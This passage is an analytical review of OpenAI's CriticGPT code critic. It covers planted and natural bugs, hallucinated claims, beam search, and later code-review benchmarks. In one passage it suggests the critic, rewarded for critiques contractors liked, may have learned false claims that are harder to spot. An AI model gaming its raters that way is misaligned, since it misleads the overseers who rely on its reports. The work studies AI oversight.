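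The contractors did much worse than the models on planted bugs, even though they spent fifty minutes on a few dozen lines. After looking through the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues concluded that the main reason was that contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help. They ranked gaps in knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, second and the difficulty of some planted bugs third. This ranking is the researchers' judgement, as they did not measure the three effects separately.

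Longer critiques have an advantage because each extra comment is another chance to mention the reference bug. If each comment had an independent 30% chance of doing so, critiques with two comments would catch 51% of bugs and those with four would catch 76%. Real comments aren't independent, but McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug. In its standard setting, CriticGPT commented on an average of four passages per program. Some of its lead may therefore come from how much it wrote, and contractors might have narrowed the gap if they'd had a stronger reason to keep looking after finding the first bug.

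The contractors declined only 4% of tasks, usually because a question was not in English or the task was broken. They evidently reviewed some programs that used libraries they did not know well. A software company would probably try to give such code to someone who knew the library.

McAleese and colleagues write that some people could surely outperform the models. They claim only that the human reviewers in their comparison represent the contractors who worked on ChatGPT and CriticGPT. That is the right comparison for OpenAI's purpose, since a critic is useful if it improves on the people who would otherwise rate the code alone, but it is not evidence that either model could beat an expert reviewer.

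### Planted bugs

ChatGPT, prompted only to write a critique, caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, even though contractors had submitted many of those bugs partly because ChatGPT had missed them at least once. CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. The bar chart of these catch rates doesn't give exact figures. McAleese and colleagues also report that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

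The researchers compared the effect of the training with that of using a bigger model. They trained models of many sizes and recorded how much computing power each had used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and at a given size CriticGPT (RL only), the version without the search step, missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT. By extending ChatGPT's trend, the researchers estimated that it would need roughly 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT (RL only) at GPT-4's size.

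They call this a naive extrapolation, and small errors in the trend would change the result a lot. If the miss rate falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and that amount is a fifth smaller than estimated, ChatGPT would need about 70 times the compute. If the amount is a fifth larger, it would need about 17 times.

Even at the lower end, this is a large gain from a few months of data collection. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the contractors' work, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind the critic mainly trained on.

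### Preferences on natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues report exact preference rates for three comparisons on Human Detected Bugs. They give 69% confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error to either side. The table adds approximate values for the more familiar 95% intervals, which are nearly twice as wide. The last column, also calculated here from the published rates, converts each rate to a lead in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings.

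| Comparison on natural bugs | Preference rate | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% | 91 |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% | 90 |
| People with CriticGPT over people alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% | 73 |

All three results are very unlikely to be chance, because even the wider intervals stay well above 50%.

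Elo makes it easier to compare these leads with the one on planted bugs. If contractors prefer one critic's critiques with probability p, its lead is

Elo lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

CriticGPT was preferred to people in 80% of comparisons on planted bugs, or four wins for every loss, which is a lead of about 240 Elo points. On natural bugs the rate was 63%, or about 1.7 wins for every loss, which is a lead of roughly 90 points. Its lead was therefore less than half as large on natural bugs.

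The other comparison in the table points to an explanation for this result other than a failure of transfer. On natural bugs, CriticGPT's critiques led human ones by 91 Elo points and ChatGPT's by 90. If Elo leads add up as the scale assumes, contractors should have liked ChatGPT's critiques about as much as human ones, though a rough calculation puts the share of comparisons in which they preferred ChatGPT's anywhere between 42% and 58%. On planted bugs, however, contractors preferred ChatGPT's critiques to human ones.

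ChatGPT seems to have lost most or all of its lead over people on natural bugs, and poor transfer can't explain that, because ChatGPT had none of the critic's training on planted bugs. More likely, the human critiques were relatively better on natural bugs, which were easier for people and had entered the test set only because someone from the same pool of contractors had noticed them. The drop in CriticGPT's lead over people is therefore weak evidence for or against transfer. Its lead over ChatGPT is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how well the contractors did.

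The last row of the table covers contractors who started from a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. Their critiques beat those of unassisted people slightly less often than CriticGPT's own critiques did, although the intervals overlap. Their edits removed some false claims, but there is no sign that they made the critiques more popular overall.

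### Comprehensiveness on both sets

CriticGPT wrote comprehensive critiques more often than ChatGPT on both natural and planted bugs. Contractors wrote them substantially more often with CriticGPT's help than without it, but not more often than CriticGPT did alone, so CriticGPT must also have written them more often than unassisted contractors.

These results are better evidence that CriticGPT notices natural bugs than the 63% figure is, because being concise or avoiding nitpicks cannot make a critique more comprehensive. But extra length can, and the full CriticGPT includes a search step, FSBS, that lengthens critiques.

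Without that step, CriticGPT (RL only) compared more favourably with ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues explain that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. They do not name these types, but a hypothetical example is misunderstanding the user's whole request. A contractor who edits one line of a working program may seldom introduce that error. If so, comments about it would seldom have earned a reward during training, and the critic could have learned to stop making them.

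CriticGPT (RL only) made fewer but more accurate claims. It had a smaller training budget than the production version of ChatGPT, but it beat a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar budget.

The comparison uses CBI for planted bugs and comprehensiveness for natural ones, so part of the apparent gap between them could come from critics being cautious. A short critique with one accurate comment can get full marks on CBI but is less likely to be comprehensive. Comparing CBI on both kinds of bug would show how much of the gap remains.

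FSBS improved results on both sets for both CriticGPT and ChatGPT. Training on planted bugs may therefore have narrowed what the critic reported, while the search step made it report more. The 30-fold estimate also cannot be assumed to hold for natural bugs, because it concerns CriticGPT (RL only), which was sometimes less comprehensive on them than a ChatGPT that had started from the same pre-trained model.

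### Catch rates from later systems

In 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its rating process. In a later post about its Codex code reviewer, OpenAI described CriticGPT as research that had shaped its methods but was meant for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment.

Developers of newer reviewers have published catch rates on bugs from real projects. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a benchmark of 219 proposed changes to open-source software. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs on a budget of $3 per review, while the best single-model set-up caught 61.3%.

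In a harder test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had to find 21 known logic bugs, places where software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 11 from the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule. A rediscovery counted only if the model supplied an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently, so nobody had to judge whether a written comment matched the bug's description.

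These rates can't be compared with CBI because the code, bugs and scoring differ. Results on published bugs also depend on the bugs' age, because models can recall older ones. When the Anthropic researchers asked models about the 21 bugs without showing them any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed later.

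## Hallucinated bugs and nitpicks

A critic can catch more bugs by flagging more of the program, so its catch rate means little unless we also know how many of its claims were wrong. McAleese and colleagues tracked two kinds of unhelpful comment, hallucinated bugs, which are claimed problems that the code does not have, and nitpicks, which are true but trivial. Hallucinated bugs do more damage because a rater who believes one may mark down a correct answer. OpenAI said its raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug.

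### Scoring whole critiques

Contractors used the seven-point scale to judge whether a critique contained at least one fake problem and whether it contained at least one nitpick. Each rating applies to the whole critique, so a critique with one false comment out of four counts the same as one in which all four are false.

This makes long critiques look worse. If each comment independently has a chance q of being false, a critique with n comments contains at least one false comment with probability

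1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each comment independently has a 10% chance of being a hallucination, the chance that a critique contains at least one is 10% with one comment, 19% with two and 34% with four. A critic that writes four comments would therefore have more than three times the hallucination rate of a person who writes one, even if their individual comments were equally reliable.

On both planted and natural bugs, human critiques had the lowest rates of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, and ChatGPT's had the highest. CriticGPT's rates were substantially lower than ChatGPT's but much higher than humans'. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT had rates between those of CriticGPT and unassisted people. The published bar charts don't give exact figures, but McAleese and colleagues call CriticGPT's absolute rate of such comments "still quite high".

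Unassisted contractors also made fewer comments, which must account for some of their advantage. It is hard to say how much, because McAleese and colleagues do not report the share of individual comments that were false.

### Two flawed critiques

In its critique of the "/safedir" program, CriticGPT caught a faulty path check but also made weaker complaints. It objected that opening files only for reading ignores users who want to write to them and "could create unintended vulnerabilities". The user hadn't asked to write to files, and read-only access is usually safer. It also commented that printing error messages might expose sensitive details. That could matter on a public web server, but much less in a small script. McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT caught a security vulnerability in this sample but overstated the severity of the other issues.

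They published another critique, of the encryption program mentioned earlier, and noted that at least one of its comments is a hallucinated bug, but they did not say which. One comment correctly says that the program throws away the authentication tag, a short code that shows whether anyone has altered the encrypted message. The other is the complaint about a clash of library names, which recommends importing "Cryptodome" instead of "Crypto". The names can clash, but "Cryptodome" is the import name of a separate edition of the library, which users have to install under a different package name. The second comment is therefore probably the one they meant, but it is partly true, so two careful raters could easily give it different scores.

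### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues used Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) to get longer critiques without a matching increase in false claims. FSBS uses the reward model from training to choose among many critiques of the same program.

The search begins by writing the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four different continuations, and the search keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then removes the signal that ends each critique, adds another opening marker, and has the critic continue each of the two in four ways. After four rounds, this has produced

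4 + (3 × 8) = 28 critiques

The search then picks the critique, from any round, with the highest value of

reward-model score + (length bonus × number of quoted passages)

Suppose the best critique with two comments has a reward-model score of 2.0 and the best with four comments has 1.5. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, their totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the search picks the shorter one. With a bonus of 0.4, the totals are 2.8 and 3.1, so it picks the longer one. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus settings, at which CriticGPT averaged two, three, four (the standard setting) or five comments.

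Forcing the critic to comment again after it has reported the only real bug makes it more likely to invent another. The search can avoid this by returning a critique from an earlier round, but only if the reward model penalizes the invented bug enough. It may not do so if the false claim is one that contractors tend to believe.

### More bugs caught, more false claims

McAleese and colleagues compared these settings on the natural bugs in Human Detected Bugs. When CriticGPT made more comments on average, contractors more often rated its critiques as more comprehensive than a rival critique, but less often as freer of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. The researchers also found that models that hallucinated more bugs tended to catch more real ones, both planted and natural.

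The chart combines hallucinated bugs and nitpicks in one score, so it doesn't show which of the two increases in the longer critiques. The difference matters because a hallucinated bug can lead a rater to give a wrong rating, while a nitpick takes up only a few seconds of the rater's time.

When the researchers applied the same search to ChatGPT, using the reward model trained on critiques, its critiques became more comprehensive but never as free of spurious claims as CriticGPT's. They were also longer, averaging four to seven comments depending on the setting. Selecting among ChatGPT's critiques evidently could not replace training the critic.

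FSBS lets OpenAI change the balance between missed bugs and false claims without retraining the critic. But McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best chatbot, because finding out would have required training a chatbot for each setting. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms in a later reviewer that OpenAI built for software developers.

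### Why teams did better than the curve

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but had fewer spurious claims. CriticGPT alone did not achieve this combination at any setting of the length bonus. This is probably because a lower bonus shortens critiques, removing good comments along with bad ones, whereas a contractor can run the code and delete only the comments that are wrong.

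Suppose each comment has a 33% chance of catching the known bug and a 10% chance of being false. The contractor deletes half of the false comments and mistakenly deletes one in twenty correct catches.

| Invented example | Catches the bug | Has a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, four comments | 80% | 34% |
| Critic, two comments | 55% | 19% |
| Critic, four comments, edited by a contractor | 78% | 19% |

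Shortening the critique and having the contractor edit it both reduce the share of critiques with false claims to 19%, but the edited critique catches far more bugs. Editing achieves this only if the contractor recognises false comments much more reliably than chance. Contractors in the real experiment often did, but teams of contractors and CriticGPT still made more false claims than people working alone, so the contractors missed some of CriticGPT's false comments.

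Experienced developers may not benefit as much. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which model-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues, but did not help them find more serious ones or save time. Teams using CriticGPT did better on serious problems, but they were compared with contractors who made few comments on their own.

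### How far contractors agreed

All these rates depend on contractors recognising a false claim. McAleese and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well contractors agreed with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance. Agreement on hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, as on comprehensiveness, was much lower than on CBI.

This is expected, because the description of the reference bug seldom helps a contractor show that some other claim is false. Whether a true complaint is trivial is partly subjective.

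If contractors' mistakes are random, the real differences between critics are larger than the measured ones. Suppose 20% of one critic's critiques and 40% of another's contain a hallucinated bug, and contractors misjudge one critique in five. The measured rates are then 32% and 44%, so a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 12. Random mistakes therefore can't easily explain why CriticGPT scored better than ChatGPT.

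Systematic mistakes are harder to rule out. Contractors may have believed confident claims about libraries they had never used. Training rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that contractors liked, so it could have learned to make false claims that are harder to recognise as false. Some of the measured drop in hallucinated bugs would then come from contractors missing more of them. McAleese and colleagues do not report having specialists check individual comments, which could have settled this.

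### The missing test on correct code

Every program in both test sets had a known bug, so a critic that called every program seriously broken would have been right each time, even if it got the details wrong. The published hallucination rates measure how often a critic makes false claims about these buggy programs, not how often it would find fault with a correct one. The second rate matters more in everyday use, where bugs are rarer.

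FSBS makes this gap more serious. It forces every critique to quote at least one passage, so the full CriticGPT cannot return an empty critique of a correct program. It could still write a harmless remark, but it was trained much more on reporting faults.

McAleese and colleagues came closest to such a test in an experiment with hard problems from programming competitions. They sampled ChatGPT many times per problem to get one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running any code. Critiques of both programs, written by an early critic without FSBS, did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't spot the bugs because it had only one attempt, while finding the programs had taken many. The critic may also have criticized the correct programs just as confidently, but McAleese and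 colleagues did not publish how often it did.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) later tested five models on over 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. They asked the models whether each program met the requirement. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs from HumanEval, one of the three collections of tasks.

| Correct programs rejected | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
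|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix any fault than when they only had to answer yes or no. For GPT-4o, the closest of the five to CriticGPT in age, the rate nearly tripled, while the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero.

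Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In almost half, the models claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. In others, they invented requirements, misread the real ones or claimed errors at boundary values. Nitpicks about style or speed were rare, but the researchers had asked only whether the code met the requirement, so the models had little reason to mention style.

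None of these models had CriticGPT's training, which reduced hallucinated bugs on buggy code, so their rates are not estimates of CriticGPT's. But they show that a model can be very good at rejecting buggy programs and still judge correct ones poorly. Tests like CriticGPT's would only partly reveal this weakness.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the trade-off between catching bugs and raising false alarms with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The model reviewed programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that had passed the visible tests, some of which failed hidden tests. In one reading, it flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs. In eight independent readings, it flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones at least once. Pooling twenty readings by three groups of models raised these figures to 48.2% and 36.0%.

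Some flags on "correct" programs may be justified, because "correct" here means only that a program passed the tests. Dong checked 20 of the flagged correct programs by running them on the inputs the reviewer had complained about. Two gave different results from the reference solution, and nine always matched it. For the other nine, the complaint included no valid input, so Dong could neither confirm nor refute it.

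Code review benchmarks can also count correct comments as false. Half of the 1,000 pull requests in *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) are clean, meaning that human reviewers asked for no substantial change and the researchers found no later fix for a bug in them. Any comment on a clean pull request counts as false. The best combination of tool and model in the main comparison had a precision of only about 17%, but that figure treats a comment as false even if it identifies a real problem that the human reviewers missed.

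Zeng and colleagues examined 100 comments that wrongly claimed a functional problem and found that 48 came from misunderstanding the surrounding code. One comment warned that a line might crash if a variable had the wrong type, although the same set of changes ensured that it had the right type. CriticGPT saw only one block of code at a time, so it would have had no way to check anything outside that block.

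More readings need not produce more false claims if something filters the results. Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading flagged it, so extra readings could add false alarms but not remove them. Zeng and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash review each pull request ten times, then combine the reviews into one and discard suggestions that looked wrong. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%, while precision, calculated from the published scores, stayed at about 17%. FSBS also filters its results, using a reward model. But when Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested agents in *CR-Bench*, instructing them to find every hidden issue could still bury the real problems among spurious ones.

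## Whether training on planted bugs caused the gains on natural ones

The full CriticGPT did better than ChatGPT on natural bugs, writing more comprehensive critiques with fewer false claims. Training on planted bugs may explain only part of this improvement, because CriticGPT also had a search step and was trained on thousands of unmodified programs. McAleese and colleagues' comparisons with several other models help narrow down the cause, but none changes only the kind of bug in the training data.

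### Compared with the production version of ChatGPT

The effect of training is clearer in CriticGPT (RL only), which has no search step. It compared well with production ChatGPT on planted bugs, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

Some imbalance between planted and natural bugs was likely from the start, because CBI on planted bugs was the researchers' main measure for most of the project. When they chose between two training set-ups, they had reason to keep the one whose critic caught more planted bugs, even if its improvements helped only with planted bugs.

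McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the weaker result on natural bugs. The critic learned "to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the planted bugs, it was generally more conservative, and it was trained with less computing power than ChatGPT.

The smaller training budget probably mattered. Production ChatGPT beat a less-trained ChatGPT on both planted and natural bugs, and neither had the critic's special training. But a smaller budget should hurt a critic on both kinds of bug, so it can't by itself explain why CriticGPT (RL only) did well on one kind and poorly on the other.

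A smaller budget can explain why a critic beats production ChatGPT on planted bugs but trails it on natural ones, if the gains from the critic's special training transfer only partly to natural bugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smaller budget lowers the critic's score by 10 percentage points on both kinds of bug, while the special training raises it by 25 points on planted bugs and 8 on natural ones. The critic then leads production ChatGPT by 15 points on planted bugs and trails it by 2 on natural ones, even though its training helped with both.

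### How a critic can learn to leave errors out

The critic may look cautious because it has learned not to report rare errors, and it may still be able to recognise them.

Take the error of misreading the user's request, and suppose that some warning sign appears in 80% of programs with this error and in 5% of programs without it. If b is the share of all programs that have the error, the chance that a program with the warning sign really has it is

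0.8b / (0.8b + 0.05(1 − b))

If contractors rarely plant a certain error, so that only 2% of the training programs contain it, a comment reporting it might be right 25% of the time. If 20% of programs in everyday use contain the error, the same comment would be right 80% of the time there. These numbers are invented, but in general a comment is more likely to be right where the error is more common. A critic that loses as much reward for a false claim as it gains for a true one earns the most reward in training by not reporting this error. It then also fails to report the error when it occurs naturally, even though the comment would usually have been right.

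If this is what happened, forcing the critic to write more comments should restore some of the missing ones. FSBS forces it to write more, and it made the critiques of natural bugs more comprehensive, enough for the full CriticGPT to overtake ChatGPT.

That is only weak evidence that the critic was leaving out valid comments, because longer critiques catch more bugs in any case. ChatGPT's critiques also became more comprehensive with the same search, even though it had never learned to ignore errors that contractors seldom plant. FSBS also selects critiques with a reward model trained on the same rankings, and that model may undervalue comments about rare errors just as the critic does. Catch rates for each type of error, before and after training, would settle the question, but McAleese and colleagues don't report them.

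Whatever the search restored, it should not count as a gain from training.

### Compared with a ChatGPT on a similar budget

To remove the difference in training budget, McAleese and colleagues trained another ChatGPT, including its own reward model, on a subset of ChatGPT's usual data. They kept the training length and settings closer to CriticGPT's. On natural bugs, CriticGPT (RL only) had higher precision and recall than this model, meaning it made fewer spurious claims and its critiques were more comprehensive.

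A critic can easily improve one of these at the expense of the other by writing less or more. Improving both is much harder without getting better at judging code, and CriticGPT (RL only) improved both without the search step. This is the strongest evidence that CriticGPT's training carried over to natural bugs.

The researchers chose the baseline ChatGPT from copies saved at intervals during training, picking the one with the highest CBI on planted bugs held back for validation. This favours the baseline on planted bugs but could put it at a slight disadvantage on natural ones, because the copy that catches the most planted bugs may not write the best critiques of natural bugs. This seems unlikely to account for the critic's lead in both precision and recall, but it may have made the lead look somewhat larger.

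A bigger problem is that the two models' training differed in much more than planted bugs. Contractors had ranked tens of thousands of critiques for CriticGPT's training, and in the last step of RLHF it only wrote critiques, while the baseline ChatGPT learned from ordinary chatbot data. A model that has practised a task will usually beat one that hasn't, whatever material it practised on. By the rough count from the published token totals, about half of the model critiques in CriticGPT's data concerned unmodified programs, so a critic trained on those alone might also have beaten the baseline.

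McAleese and colleagues claim that their data is more effective than the typical ChatGPT dataset for producing a code critic, even for natural bugs. This claim is about the whole dataset, and the planted bugs were only one part of it.

### A critic trained without planted bugs

The researchers also trained some critics only on unmodified programs. With the available computing budget, these critics "severely under-performed" on both planted and natural bugs.

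A critic trained only on ChatGPT's own mistakes was worse at finding ChatGPT's mistakes than a critic also trained on thousands of bugs inserted by people. This is surprising, because if similarity between training and test data mattered most, the first critic should have done better.

This comparison is also the least well documented. GPT-4 judged the critics by answering the same kinds of question that contractors answered in the main tests. McAleese and colleagues report no human evaluations of these critics, and they describe the gap without giving figures.

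GPT-4 can probably check quite reliably whether a critique mentions a bug if given a description of that bug. Judging comprehensiveness is harder because the judge has to find any other serious bugs itself, and a judge from the same model family as the critics may miss the same bugs. That would make all the critics look more comprehensive than they are. But it would not obviously favour the critics trained on planted bugs, so the direction of the result is probably right even if its size is uncertain.

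Another difficulty is that removing the tampered programs also shrinks the training data. By the same rough count, 7,300 of the 13,000 training programs were tampered with, so removing them leaves only 44%. McAleese and colleagues do not say that they added unmodified programs to replace them. Halving a dataset usually makes a model somewhat worse, but a severe drop from that alone would be unusual.

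Removing the planted bugs also removed other things, including the written descriptions and the contractors' own critiques. A critic could benefit from these, and from practising on bugs that were hard to catch, even if the planted bugs looked nothing like natural ones.

### Better labels as a rival explanation

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics trained without planted bugs failed because contractors agreed less often on which critique was better, which made the reward model worse. OpenAI's announcement also stresses that contractors could easily tell when a critique had caught a bug they had planted.

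On this view, planting bugs works mainly because it provides reliable rankings for training the reward model. A reward model that learns from these rankings to score specific, correct descriptions of bugs highly could do the same for natural bugs, even if they don't resemble the planted ones.

The researchers measured how often two contractors who compared the same pair of critiques preferred the same one. Contractors agreed significantly more often on planted bugs with a written description than on low-rated answers drawn at random from ChatGPT's training data.

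A simple model shows how much this could matter. If each contractor independently picks the better critique with probability a, two contractors agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Contractors who are right 85% of the time agree on about 75% of pairs, and those who are right 70% of the time agree on 58%. Being equally sure which of two critiques is better requires about five times as many rankings from the less reliable contractors. If their rankings also cover fewer than half as many programs, they contain less than a tenth as much information by this rough measure. With numbers like these, noisy labels and the loss of data could together cause a severe drop.

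These percentages are invented, however, and reward models are often less affected by noisy labels than the calculation suggests. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted preference labels at random and measured the reward model's average score on RewardBench, which tests whether such models prefer the better of two answers. The score fell only from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were corrupted. With entirely random labels it fell to 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

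*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) gives more support to the idea that labels matter. In its experiments on about 17,000 dialogue samples, reward models gained more from preferences the researchers classed as robust than from ambiguous or doubtful ones. It concludes that a cleaner subset of a dataset can produce better RLHF results.

Both works studied general preference data, where an occasional slip may do little harm. But contractors who compare critiques of code they don't fully understand may make the same mistake repeatedly, such as preferring whichever critique sounds more confident. Such mistakes don't average out when a reward model is trained on them, because they all favor the same kind of critique. Poor label quality is therefore a plausible reason that the critics trained without planted bugs failed, but nobody has measured how much of the failure it explains.

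The agreement figures also don't prove that training on planted bugs caused the gains on natural ones. Contractors may have agreed more on planted bugs because those bugs had descriptions, which the natural bugs lacked, or because they were more severe and clear-cut. The researchers also settled ties at random, which lowers agreement wherever two critiques are about equally good, as they may be when neither mentions a serious bug.

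### Good labels are not always enough

An experiment with perfect labels suggests that label quality isn't the only thing that matters. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to notice mistakes in their own working as they multiplied four-digit numbers and solved small Sudoku puzzles. A program inserted wrong steps into some of the correct solutions, following each with a statement that a mistake had occurred and then the right step. The models learned to produce the statement and the correction.

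The inserted mistakes closely resembled natural ones. For multiplication, the researchers collected 100 solutions containing a model's own mistake, then sampled 10,000 mistakes from their program for each solution. At least one of the 10,000 was identical to the model's mistake in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

The models still recognised natural mistakes much less often than inserted ones. On multiplication, a version of Google's Gemma recognised 83% of the inserted mistakes but only 20% of the natural ones, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen recognised 100% and 78%. On Sudoku, Qwen's rate fell from 94% to 8%, but the check for identical mistakes covered only multiplication.

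Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. A model makes natural mistakes at steps where it is prone to go wrong, and it may accept a wrong number there for the same reason it would have written it. The same number inserted at a random step is easier to reject. CriticGPT could have had a similar problem, since it came from the model family that powered ChatGPT and may have shared some of the misunderstandings behind ChatGPT's bugs.

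The comparison is limited because these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and learned by imitation on two toy tasks, while CriticGPT was far larger, reviewed many kinds of program and learned through reinforcement learning. CriticGPT also did better on natural bugs than the ChatGPT with a similar budget, so its skill clearly did not collapse in the same way. Still, the toy-task experiment shows that reliable labels, even for the right kinds of mistake, don't guarantee transfer.

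*RTLReviewBench* (2026) also suggests that a bug's context affects how easily it is caught. It gave twelve language models 42 hardware designs, written in code that describes digital circuits. Each design came in two versions, one with a bug that a language model had made and one with a small planted change, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). One explanation the paper offers is that a planted change alters a single visible symbol, while a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right.

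Simple rules generated those planted bugs, and nobody tried to hide them, so they were probably much easier to catch than the ones contractors planted for CriticGPT. The test also didn't measure the effect of training. But it compared planted and natural bugs in the same design and still found a difference. The two CriticGPT test sets didn't allow that comparison because they used different programs.

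If a critic needs training on natural bugs to catch them, CriticGPT got some from the thousands of unmodified programs in its training data. Those programs may have exposed it to ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes, while the planted bugs may have trained the reward model to recognize a good critique. The critics trained without planted bugs did not have those examples to learn from. McAleese and colleagues do not report results for a critic trained only on planted bugs, so it is unclear how much the unmodified programs contributed.

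### The missing experiment

Training a critic on natural bugs with written descriptions would separate the effect of good labels from the effect of planting bugs. McAleese and colleagues do not report such an experiment. The table shows where it would fit among the critics they did train.

| Bugs in the training programs | Contractors have a description | Contractors have no description |
|---|---|---|
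| Planted | CriticGPT (which also used some unmodified programs) | Not reported |
| Natural | Not reported | Critic trained without planted bugs |

If a critic trained on natural bugs with descriptions did as well as CriticGPT on new natural bugs, the descriptions would explain most of the benefit, and planting bugs would only be a convenient way to get them. If it did better, the difference would measure how much CriticGPT lost by learning to ignore errors that contractors seldom plant. If it did worse, that would suggest planted bugs have some other advantage, perhaps because they are harder or more severe.

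OpenAI had at least some of the data needed to train a critic on natural bugs for comparison, because ChatGPT's raters had already described the natural bugs in the Human Detected Bugs test set. A fair comparison with training on planted bugs would have needed several thousand more described natural bugs, to match the number of planted ones. The planted bugs would also have needed to be of similar difficulty, since natural bugs get described only if somebody notices them.

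The other untested combination would be easier to test. Contractors who had not planted the bugs could rank critiques of the same tampered programs without seeing the bug descriptions, and the researchers could train a second critic on those rankings. Both critics would learn from the same programs and bugs, so any difference between them would have to come from the labels.

Researchers have since run more controlled comparisons on related tasks. *RXSynth* (2026), which studies Java programs that crash while running, varies the source of the training data but uses the same real bugs for testing. Its synthetic bugs derive from real ones, and a model could have recognised a test bug from a related one it had seen in training. Before testing a model on a real bug, the researchers therefore removed all synthetic bugs derived from it from the model's training data. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and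 colleagues, 2025) compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones as training data, but for agents that repair code rather than critics that describe its faults.

The answer would affect what a developer should pay contractors to do. If most of the benefit comes from the bug descriptions, raters could write down the bugs they find during their normal work, and the critic could be trained on those. But raters would find severe bugs less often than they could plant them, and would miss many of the hardest ones, so planting may be worthwhile even if each natural bug is better training material than a planted one.

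## Bugs that no reviewer had already found

Raters had already noticed every natural bug in Human Detected Bugs, so that test set cannot show whether a critic finds bugs that raters miss. McAleese and colleagues ran two other experiments in which nobody had pointed out an error beforehand. In one, CriticGPT looked for problems in answers that a rater had called flawless. In the other, they tested whether an early critic helped people choose between two competition programs. OpenAI has since put a newer AI reviewer into daily use, and other researchers have tested similar products on bugs that human reviewers missed.

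### Answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues took a large subset of the ChatGPT training data that one annotator had rated as flawless, and had CriticGPT (RL only) write one critique of each answer. When the critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, second contractors who saw no critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

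The 24% and 6% describe different samples, so they don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding errors. The critic selected the answers behind the 24%. Those answers were probably worse than average, so contractors might have marked down more than 6% of them even without reading a critique. If they would have marked down 15%, for example, selection would account for half of the 18-point gap and reading the critique for the other half. McAleese and colleagues do not report having contractors re-rate the selected answers without critiques, which would have separated the two effects.

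Contractors may also have confirmed some problems that don't exist, and it is hard to say how many without an independent check. The 6% may include some mistaken ratings too.

We also can't work out from the 24% how many "flawless" answers contained errors, because McAleese and colleagues do not report what share the critic flagged. If it flagged half of them, contractors confirmed a substantial problem in 12% of all the "flawless" answers. If it flagged a tenth, they did so in only 2.4%. Both figures leave out errors in answers that the critic did not flag.

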